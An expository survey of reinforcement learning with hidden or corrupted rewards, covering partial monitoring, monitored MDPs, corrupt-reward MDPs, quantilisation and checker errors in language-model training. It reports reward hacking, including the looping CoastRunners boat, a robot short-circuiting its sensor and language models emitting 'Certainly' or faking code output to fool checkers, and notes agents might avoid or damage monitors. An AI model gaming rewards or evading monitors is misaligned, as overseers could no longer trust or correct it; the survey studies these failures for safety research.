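The simplest model of this problem is partial monitoring, which Aldo Rustichini introduced in a 1999 paper. A game consists of two tables. One gives the loss L(a, o) for each action a and outcome o, and the other gives the signal Φ(a, o). The learner knows both tables. In each round it chooses an action without knowing the outcome, then sees only the signal. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, describe the orchard's choice like this:

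| Action | Loss if rotten | Loss if healthy | Signal if rotten | Signal if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the apple | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Taste the apple | 0 | 1 | "rotten" | "healthy" |

Tasting a healthy apple costs 1 because the orchard can no longer sell it. Regret here is the learner's total loss over T rounds, minus the total loss of the best single action repeated in every round. A game's difficulty is the regret that the best learning method can guarantee against any sequence of outcomes. According to the classification theorem, this regret can grow in only four ways:

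| Class | Growth of regret | After a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

Antos and colleagues proved this for almost all games with two outcomes. The theorem now covers every game with finitely many actions and outcomes, as Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) explain in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*. They caution that it concerns only the rate at which regret grows. The constant that multiplies this rate depends on the game and is poorly understood.

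A game is trivial if one action is at least as good as every other action, whatever the outcome. The learner can then repeat that action and needs no signals. The other three classes differ in what the signals reveal.

### Global and local observability

To choose well, a learner needs to know only the differences between the losses of its actions. A game is globally observable if the signals determine these differences. Formally, for every pair of actions a and b there must be a function w such that

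L(a, o) − L(b, o) = Σ_c w(c, Φ(c, o)) for every outcome o, where c runs over all the actions

In the orchard, selling an apple loses 1 more than tasting it if the apple is rotten and 1 less if it is healthy. The function w can therefore be +1 for the signal "rotten", −1 for "healthy" and 0 for no signal. Tasting some apples lets the agent estimate which action is better on average.

Now suppose the orchard can no longer taste the apples it throws away. The losses stay the same, but neither action gives a signal. No function w can work, because the same two blank signals would have to add up to +1 for a rotten apple and −1 for a healthy one. The game is hopeless, and as with the crossed wires in the factory, the orchard's regret must be at least T/2 either when every apple is rotten or when every apple is healthy. Tossing a coin for each apple keeps the regret to at most T/2.

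Leaving aside some borderline cases, locally observable games are easy, and games that are only globally observable are hard. Two actions are neighbours if each is best for some range of outcome frequencies and the two ranges meet. A game is locally observable if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, the sum above needs only the signals from a and b.

Spam filtering can be an easy or a hard game. The filter can put a message in the inbox or the spam folder, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, and neither action gives it any feedback. It can also ask the user, who always answers correctly, for a loss of c. If c = 0.3, the inbox is the best choice when less than 30% of messages are spam, the spam folder is best when more than 70% are, and asking is best in between. Each pair of neighbouring actions includes asking, which reveals the correct label, so the game is easy.

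If c = 0.6, asking is never the best action, because the better guess loses at most 0.5 on average. The inbox and the spam folder are now neighbours, but the filter cannot compare them without asking, which always loses at least 0.1 more than the better guess. This makes the game hard. A rough calculation gives the exponent 2/3. After n questions, the filter's estimate of the share of spam is off by about 1/√n, so it could lose about that much extra on every later message. The total extra loss is then roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3).

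In an easy game, the learner gives up little reward to get information when it needs that information most. If half of the apples are rotten, the learner cannot tell whether tasting or selling is better, but it also loses nothing on average by tasting an apple instead of selling it.

Many learning methods rely on optimism, which means choosing whichever action could plausibly be best. An optimistic filter would never ask when c = 0.6, so it would never learn. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, instead recommend information-directed sampling, which in each round chooses the action probabilities that minimise the squared estimated regret divided by the information gained. They show that its regret grows at close to the best possible rate in every class of game with finitely many actions.

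### Adding context

A real spam filter can read a message before deciding what to do with it. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, study games in which the learner first sees a context like this, and the probability of each outcome depends on it. The learner now competes with a policy that knows these probabilities for every context. Regret in easy and hard games still grows as √T and T^(2/3), but earlier methods with these guarantees either required impractical calculations or assumed a simple, roughly linear link between context and outcome. The new method can use any prediction model, including a non-linear one:

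1. The model uses past contexts, actions and signals to predict the probability of each outcome in the present context.
2. The learner calculates the expected loss of each action and finds the action b with the lowest.
3. In a hard game, it usually takes b but occasionally picks an action at random. In an easy game, it takes each other action a with probability 1/(k + κ × gap), where k is the number of actions, κ is a setting and the gap is how much more a is expected to lose than b. Otherwise it takes b.
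4. It sees the signal and updates the model.

With two actions and κ = 40, the learner tries the apparently worse action 10% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 3% of the time when it is 0.8. The guarantees assume that one of the learner's models is correct.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested the method on a service that answers questions with either a weak language model, which is almost free, or a strong one, which costs 1 per question. A wrong answer from the weak model costs more than 1, but the service can detect the error only by also asking the strong model. This is the same problem as the apple game. On 12,648 yes-or-no questions, the new method had a lower average cost than an earlier one built for easy games. The non-linear version of the new method also beat a method designed specifically for apple tasting. However, they tuned every method with hindsight and treated the strong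 model's answers as correct.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

In all these games, an action affects only the current round. A robot's actions can also change where it is and whether anyone will see what it does next. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a monitor, a separate process that determines whether the agent sees its reward.

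The environment has a state and a true reward, rᴱ, as usual. The monitor has its own state, such as whether a camera is on, and its own actions, such as pressing the camera's switch. It can also have its own reward, rᴹ, which is negative if monitoring costs something. The monitor's next state can depend on the states and actions of both. The agent sees both states but receives the observed reward r̂ᴱ instead of rᴱ, and r̂ᴱ may be ⊥, which means that the monitor shows nothing. The agent's goal is still to maximise

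Σₜ γᵗ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ), where γ is the discount factor

This total includes the rewards the agent never sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who rewards an agent for its work and then leaves. The task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

A learner that reads ⊥ as zero can misjudge actions whose rewards are hidden. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) describe a simulated robot that earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. At any step it can ask to see its reward, which subtracts 0.2. Watering a dry plant is therefore worth 0.8 with monitoring and 1 without it. If the robot treats hidden rewards as zero, these values appear to be 0.8 and 0, so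 watering seems worthwhile only with monitoring. In the experiment, this robot learned to ask for monitoring all the time.

A second robot discarded the steps with hidden rewards. This did not solve the problem either, because the robot learned to ask for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. A third robot trained a model to predict rewards from the ones it had seen, and used the predictions whenever the monitor showed nothing. It soon stopped asking for monitoring and learned to water the plants almost optimally.

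Treating hidden rewards as zero can also have the opposite effect. If most feedback is negative, an agent will seem to do better when it isn't monitored. Parisi and colleagues warn that it might then avoid its monitors or damage them.

### Exploring when rewards are hidden

An agent needs to see rewards to model them well, but optimism can prevent it from seeing them. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end and cannot see the value of either coin unless it first pushes a button to turn on a monitor, which carries a penalty.

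An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are very valuable, so it takes the nearer one, which is the small coin. If it could see the reward, it would lower its estimate and try the other coin. But the monitor is off, so it learns nothing and keeps going back to the small coin. The best policy is to collect the large coin with the monitor off, but the agent can discover this only by accepting a penalty to turn the monitor on.

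The solution in this 2024 paper is to make exploration independent of reward:

1. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each combined state of the environment and monitor. Its goal is the least-tried combination of state and action.
2. It divides log t, where t is the number of steps so far, by the number of times it has tried the goal. If the result is above a fixed threshold, it heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.
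3. To reach the goal quickly, it uses a separate set of estimates, which it learns by giving itself a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The monitor cannot hide this reward.
4. It updates its reward model whenever it sees a true reward, and uses the model's predictions to estimate values when it does not.

With a threshold of 1, the agent explores after 1,000 steps if it has tried some combination fewer than 7 times. After a million steps, that cutoff has risen only to 14. The agent therefore keeps trying everything, but spends a shrinking share of its time on exploration. The paper proves that its behaviour approaches the optimal policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and it can see every reward under some condition of the monitor.

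The proof also requires a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. It therefore doesn't cover faulty sensors or supervisors who misjudge work they only partly saw.

Parisi and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, and another showed rewards only after the agent performed a particular sequence of penalized actions. The new method was the only one of six to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination of world and monitor. Optimism worked best when the world was predictable and all rewards were visible, but it failed even with the random monitor.

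### When some rewards can never be seen

An agent sometimes can't observe its rewards, for example when its supervisor never works in the evening or when a robot has to enter rooms without sensors. If two possible reward functions agree on everything the agent can see but no policy is best for both, the agent can never know that its policy is optimal. Researchers call such a problem unsolvable.

Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the best guarantee instead. They assume that every reward the agent can never see has the lowest possible value, and look for the policy that is optimal under that assumption. Suppose one path leads to gold and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never observe which, even after taking the second path. Under this assumption, the agent should choose the gold, even though it may miss the treasure.

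The difficulty is that an agent cannot immediately distinguish a reward that is hard to see from one that it can never see. Optimism would make it search for the second kind for ever, while pessimism would make it give up on the first kind too soon. The 2025 algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. The agent estimates the rewards and transitions from its experience.
2. In "optimise" episodes, it assumes the worst about any environment reward it has never seen. It adds a bonus to its other estimates, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.
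3. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and tries to see new rewards. If it has tried an action n times without seeing the reward, it estimates that the chance of seeing it next time is at most 1 − e^(−β/n), where β sets how cautious the estimate is.
4. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so they become rare.

With β = 3, the upper estimate in the third step falls from 95% after one failure to 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent therefore has less and less reason to try, though it never rules out seeing the reward.

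The theoretical version of the algorithm, which fixes the number of observe episodes in advance, comes with a limit on how long learning can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best guaranteed value on all but about

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ) steps

This limit leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of combined states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows rewards half as often, the limit doubles. Kazemipour and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ, even in a problem with only one state. If every reward is visible under some condition, the best guaranteed policy is the optimal one.

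In one test, an agent had to reach a treasure with a reward of 1 while avoiding squares with a reward of −10, which the monitor never showed. The new algorithm learned to avoid these squares, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 algorithm kept visiting them because its initial guesses about their rewards were random and it never received data to correct them. Starting with pessimistic guesses would eventually have fixed this. The new algorithm also did better on 43 of 48 other benchmarks and about equally well on the remaining five. When the researchers gave it the monitor's rules in advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps to learn the 5% version of the task.

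The hidden squares were as bad as the algorithm assumed, so this test did not show the harm that pessimism can cause. For example, if plants in an unmonitored room need water, an agent that assumes the worst about watering them will let them die.

### Generalising to unmonitored places

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried a less pessimistic approach. Their watering robot could see its rewards only in the left half of a room. The problem is formally unsolvable, since nothing the robot sees rules out a penalty for watering plants on the right. But its reward model was a neural network that treated similar-looking plants alike, which in effect served as a prior assumption about the hidden rewards. The robot learned to water the plants in both halves almost equally well.

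The same assumption failed when the researchers added cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus reduced the reward by 1. The robot had never seen cacti in the monitored half, and it watered them about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. These models tended to agree about familiar plants but could disagree about new ones. At each step of training the policy, they sampled ten models and used only the one that gave the lowest reward. After the robot had seen both ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half, they tested it on new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind about 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants in the monitored half. With the cautious policy,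 it watered the new kind about 0.8 times per episode and ordinary plants no less often than before.

This protects new plants that water would harm, but leaves those that need water too dry. The protection depends on the models disagreeing. If all 500 made the same mistake about a new plant, the policy would be no more cautious than before.

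## Learning when rewards are corrupted

An agent's reward may be wrong even when the agent can see it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

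*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats the boat race as one case of a general problem. In another of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. The boat's designers chose a poor measure and the robot's sensor broke, but both agents receive a high reward for doing something worthless.

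Their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, adds one part to an ordinary decision process. The agent always knows which state s it is in. That state has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

In an uncorrupted state, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent knows neither the true reward function Ṙ nor the corruption function C, and its regret depends only on the true reward.

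The corruption depends on the state, so it does not average out. If a sensor adds random error with an average of zero, the robot can estimate the true reward by averaging its readings over many visits. In the shower, however, the robot gets the same false reading every time.

### A mirror image for every world

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all worlds. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, and the proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

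1. In the mirror world, a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead.
2. The mirror world's corruption function reverses this change before applying the original function: C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). The observed rewards are therefore the same in both worlds.
3. A policy that sees the same things behaves in the same way. If its expected true reward over t steps is G in the original world, it is t − G in the mirror world.
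4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m.
5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

The worst policy in the original world has regret M − m. Applying the argument to the world where this regret is largest proves the theorem. The factory with the crossed wires is an example of such a pair of worlds.

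A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes is assuming that the shower's reward is the false one. Its observations fit equally well with a world in which the reward for cakes is false and the robot should stay in the shower.

The worst-case loss can be much higher than half of the maximum, which is only a lower limit. Suppose the agent can stay in any of 100 states. Whatever its policy, it will spend at most 1% of its time in at least one of them. If that state has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0, the agent loses at least 0.99 a step on average.

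### Why inferring the true reward can fail

An agent therefore needs some assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that the designers may have made certain states safe from corruption, such as those inside the laboratory. They call the remaining states "risky". They reject the assumption that observed and true reward never differ by much, because the errors in their examples are large.

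They also make the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High true rewards are also common among the risky states. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of these states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

Even this isn't enough for two natural kinds of agent. The first maximises the reward it expects to observe. The second is Bayesian: it treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. For any number n of risky states, as long as n is at least q and q is at least 2, some set of worlds meets all the assumptions and yet gives both agents a worst-case average regret that approaches

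1 − 1/n

Suppose the agent has visited all ten risky states and seen rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It knows that at most two of these are false. The first agent settles in the state that shows 1. But that state could really be worth 0.1, while the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. The agent would then lose 0.9 on every step forever, even though only two states are corrupt and high true rewards are still common.

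The Bayesian agent might be more suspicious, but it will still prefer some state, given its prior and the ten numbers. If it prefers the state that shows 0.7, then in some possible world that state is worth 0.1 and the one that shows 0.1 is worth 1. If it distrusts high rewards so much that it prefers the state that shows 0.1, then in some possible world nothing is corrupt and it has chosen the worst state.

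More data cannot help, because the agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, and each visit gives the same number. An agent could avoid this problem if it could learn about the shower's reward while standing in the kitchen.

The result for the Bayesian agent requires that the prior give every world in the set a positive probability, and that it make a single state strictly better than the rest for at least one pattern of observed rewards. Almost all priors meet the second condition. The exceptions are some very uniform ones, which leave several states tied.

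This result concerns the worst-case world, which the agent may have good reason to think improbable. Suppose nothing is corrupt in nine worlds out of ten, and the highest and lowest rewards are swapped in the tenth. If the agent stays in the state where the observed reward is 1, its average true reward is 0.91 per step, more than in any other state. The Bayesian agent makes a serious mistake only if its prior underestimates corruption in the states it comes to prefer.

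Corruption is particularly likely to matter when an agent searches for the highest reward. If one state in a thousand has a faulty sensor that wrongly shows the maximum, a randomly chosen state will rarely be that one, but an agent searching for the highest reward will go straight to it.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a way of searching less hard in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015); MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was a researcher. Instead of choosing the option with the highest score, a quantiliser picks at random from the options that score well. Everitt and colleagues adapt this to corrupt rewards:

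1. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state.
2. It lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. It picks one of these at random, with equal probabilities, and stays there.

In the example with ten states, a threshold of 0.55 leaves the five states with observed rewards from 0.6 to 1. If the state with an observed reward of 1 has a true reward of 0.1, the agent's expected true reward is 0.62 per step. Its regret is 0.38, compared with 0.9 for the other two agents.

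Under the same assumptions as before, with N states of which at most q are corrupt, setting δ = 1 − √(q/N) guarantees that

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

This bound comes from a trade-off in setting the threshold δ. At least (1 − δ)N states have a true reward of δ or more, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most about q/((1 − δ)N), and otherwise earns at least δ. Raising δ increases the minimum reward from an uncorrupted state, but it also leaves fewer states to choose from, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the best threshold is about 0.97, which leaves around 32 states, and the regret is at most 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

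Randomness helps only because the corrupt states may be the ones a predictable agent would choose. If corruption struck states at random, randomness would achieve nothing. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Many learning algorithms sometimes take a random action. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state and one leads to an honest state with a slightly lower observed reward, a random action will almost always lead to the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time.

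Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles had 0.1. They compared quantilisation, at three thresholds, with a standard algorithm called Q-learning and with a softmax version, which takes an action more often the higher its estimated value. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column is the reward one would expect from a random choice among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile:

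| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilisation | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilisation did about as well as expected with two or four goal tiles, although its results varied greatly from run to run. With one goal tile, all three thresholds should leave the same two tiles to choose from, but the highest threshold gave a true reward of only 0.05, so the agent in the experiment evidently didn't always follow the idealised procedure. The regret bound doesn't apply to these grids, since most tiles have low rewards.

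In most real tasks, an agent can't earn a high reward by staying in one state, so a more general quantiliser picks among policies instead. These policies must get their rewards from separate sets of states, because otherwise many of them might be routes to the same corrupt state. This version is purely theoretical, since it has to estimate the value of every policy, and its guarantee is weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards. Quantilisation still looks promising for the boat race, where circling scored only 20% more than human play. The agent could give up about a sixth of the circling score and choose from many ways of finishing the race.

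### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Taylor's original quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as human demonstrations. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction p, so it takes no action more than 1/p times as often as the people did. If the people's actions cause hidden harm averaging k, the quantiliser's actions cause at most k/p on average. With the top 10%, that is at most ten times as much harm.

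Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization gives the best possible guarantee if the score can overestimate performance without limit but underestimate it by at most a fixed amount. When these limits are reversed, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilisers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a faulty score. In all three, they earned more true reward than an agent that maximised the score. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantiliser did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

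*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that making agents optimise less strongly will reduce their performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

Language models already use a similar form of limited optimisation, called best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers, and a second model, which estimates reward, picks the best. This makes any given answer at most N times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as N increases, the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward first rises and then collapses. Its method for finding the best N requires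 some samples of the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the estimated reward of unusual answers, since those estimates are the least reliable.

### Random noise and bounded corruption

Random errors are easier to handle. Suppose a program marks answers as right (1) or wrong (0). It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, whatever else the answer contains. If r is the correct mark, the average observed reward is

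ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, right answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The agent can therefore still learn to prefer right answers, although it needs more data than it would with uncorrupted rewards. Wrong answers earn more on average only if the two error rates add up to more than 1.

An adversary does more harm than noise, but an agent can still learn if the adversary has limited power. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, let an adversary replace each reward with any number at all, with a fixed probability ε of less than 1/2. Their algorithm keeps a separate record of the rewards for each state and action, and discards extreme values before averaging. After T steps, the error in its estimates of long-term reward is roughly proportional to

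1/√T + √ε

Only the first term shrinks with more data. The second is larger if the true rewards vary a lot or if the agent rarely visits some state. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

No algorithm can remove the second term. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 about once in 100 tries and 0 otherwise. In one world, these rewards are real and average about 0.1. In another, the true reward is always 0 and an adversary with ε = 0.01 adds the 10s. The data look the same in both worlds, so the agent's estimate of the average true reward must be off by at least about 0.05 in one of them.

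Maity and Mitra show that if the true reward for an action never varies, the agent can recover it exactly by taking the median of its readings. This works because their model spreads corruption over all visits, so most readings in each state are correct. The median fails in states where every reading is wrong, such as the shower, and Everitt and colleagues allow a few of these.

Other researchers limit the total amount of corruption, C, over the whole of training. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes how the bounds on regret improved for an agent that repeatedly chooses among K actions. Let H be the sum of 1/gap over the inferior actions, where the gap is how much worse an action is than the best one. The first bound, from 2018, grew as K × C × H, and a 2019 result reduced this to K × C + H. With ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and C = 100, the bound falls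 from 90,000 to 1,090, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), the best possible regret in problems with changing states grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes plus the total corruption, C. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) consider an adversary that sees each action before it changes the reward. Many algorithms divide an observed reward by the probability of the action that earned it, so an error in the reward for an action with a probability of 1% is multiplied by 100. An adversary can exploit this by waiting for rare actions. Di and Gu's algorithm corrects for this, and its regret grows as d√T + dC, where d is the number of features that describe an action. However, the algorithm needs to know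 C in advance.

These guarantees are useful if C is much smaller than the number of steps. A robot that stands in the shower for a million steps, with an error of 1 at each step, has a total corruption C of a million. A regret bound of that size is uninformative because the robot could never lose more than that.

### Random and systematic errors in language-model training

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with rewards from an automatic checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic checking errors by training models on sums with long decimals. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. The results were very different with a systematic error, where the checker also accepted any answer containing a particular word.

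When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it. Its reasoning was mostly sound, but the model stopped improving because it received the maximum reward whether or not the answer was right. When the word was "python", the model learned to write computer code and make up the result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*).

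Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often a rewarded pattern appears before training and by whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than others. A common pattern that tends to appear in worse answers makes performance collapse. A pattern that tends to appear in better answers spreads, even if it is rare at first, and performance levels off too soon. A rare pattern that tends to appear in worse answers usually dies out.

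A checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. A second accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at first, but it produced worse results. Another rejected every answer in English, which included almost all the correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese, so the checker only delayed its training.

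Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern in their review of 58 studies. In one study, a model trained with 40% of its rewards reversed scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, the checker was a language model that accepted stock opening phrases as answers, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". There are exceptions. Random errors on 30% of questions made one model collapse, and faulty software tests did little harm when the model didn't learn to exploit them. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

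In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a reliable checker at every tenth training step was enough to stop performance from levelling off early. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that fooled the other, unreliable checker.

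## Checking a reward from more than one place

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every state is "self-observing", as Everitt and colleagues put it, so no report from elsewhere can contradict the false reward the robot gets in the shower. But a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is useless, and the short circuit would not affect that report.

Everitt and colleagues model this as decoupled feedback. Whenever the agent is in a state s, it receives a pair

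(s′, R̂ₛ(s′))

Here s′ is a randomly picked state, possibly s itself, and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward of s′ as reported to the agent in s. If s offers no information about s′, the report is blank. Any other report is false if it differs from the true reward, Ṙ(s′). Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report about another state is blank.

Either arrangement can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from s to s′ if an agent in s can receive a report on s′. For a house with three rooms, the arrows could be:

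| From | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | → shower | → shower, kitchen, laboratory |
| Kitchen | → kitchen | → shower, kitchen, laboratory |
| Laboratory | → laboratory | → shower, kitchen, laboratory |

With ordinary feedback, each room has one arrow, which loops back to that room. With decoupled feedback, three arrows lead to the shower, two of them from rooms where the sensor works.

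### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. A state is corrupt if any report the agent receives there is false, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it sees a reward of 0 in state 1 and a reward of 1 in state 2. With decoupled feedback, it learns in both places that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards:

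| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | state 2 | both |
| 0 and 1 | neither | neither |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |
| 1 and 1 | state 1 | both |

Ordinary feedback rules out only "1 and 0", so three possibilities remain. Decoupled feedback leaves just one.

This worked because the two states agreed. If state 2 had instead reported rewards of 1 and 0, the agent would know that one of the states was corrupt but not which. The agent needs reports from more states to be sure of learning the true rewards whatever the states report.

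### The majority-vote theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove a general condition. Suppose that the agent can get from any state to any other and that at most q states are corrupt. Suppose also that the agent can receive a report on each state either in a state it knows to be safe from corruption or in more than 2q different states. Then some policy learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps. The proof has four steps:

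1. A report from a safe state is true, so one is enough.
2. If the agent can receive reports on s′ in more than 2q states, at most q of those reports are false. More than q are true, and they all agree, so the majority is right.
3. The agent can collect all these reports by moving at random. Let D be the expected length of the longest journey between two states by the best route. The best route to any state s takes at most 2D steps at least half the time. With |A| actions to choose from, a random walk copies that route for 2D steps with probability at least 1/|A|²ᴰ. It therefore reaches s in at most 4D|A|²ᴰ steps on average.
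4. With |S| states, each visit to s produces a report on a particular s′ with probability 1/|S|, so the agent needs |S| visits on average. Adding this up over all |S|² pairs of states gives at most 4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³ steps.

With ten states, four actions and D = 3, the limit is about 49 million steps. An agent that planned its routes would need far fewer.

Each state needs three reporters if one state is corrupt, and five if two are. Ordinary feedback gives each state only one reporter, itself, which is enough only if no state is corrupt. An agent can sometimes manage with fewer reporters by working out which states are corrupt. For example, once a majority of reporters shows that a report from the shower is false, the agent can ignore all other reports from there and allow for one fewer corrupt state among the rest.

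Under the theorem's conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that failed in the last section shrinks to zero. An agent could achieve this in every possible world by learning the true rewards and then using a standard algorithm. The Bayesian agent gives every world a positive probability and minimises its expected regret, so it cannot keep losing a fixed amount per step in any of them.

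### When reporters share their errors

The theorem requires errors to be limited in number, but not independent. However, a shared cause can make many reports false at once. A limit is plausible for faults that depend on the agent's location, such as the short circuit, but less so for mistakes about the thing being described. If everyone in the house wrongly believes that robots benefit from showers, the robot will hear this in every room. Without any limit on corruption, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to decoupled feedback too.

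Independence matters more when every reporter makes occasional mistakes. If three sensors are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.8, this is about 0.90, but if the sensors always err together, it is only 0.80. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among the errors of three trading signals from language models. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% expected from independent signals of the same accuracy.

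A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges (ρ) was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member and far below the roughly 94% expected if the judges' errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, so no way of counting their votes could have produced the right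 answer on those.

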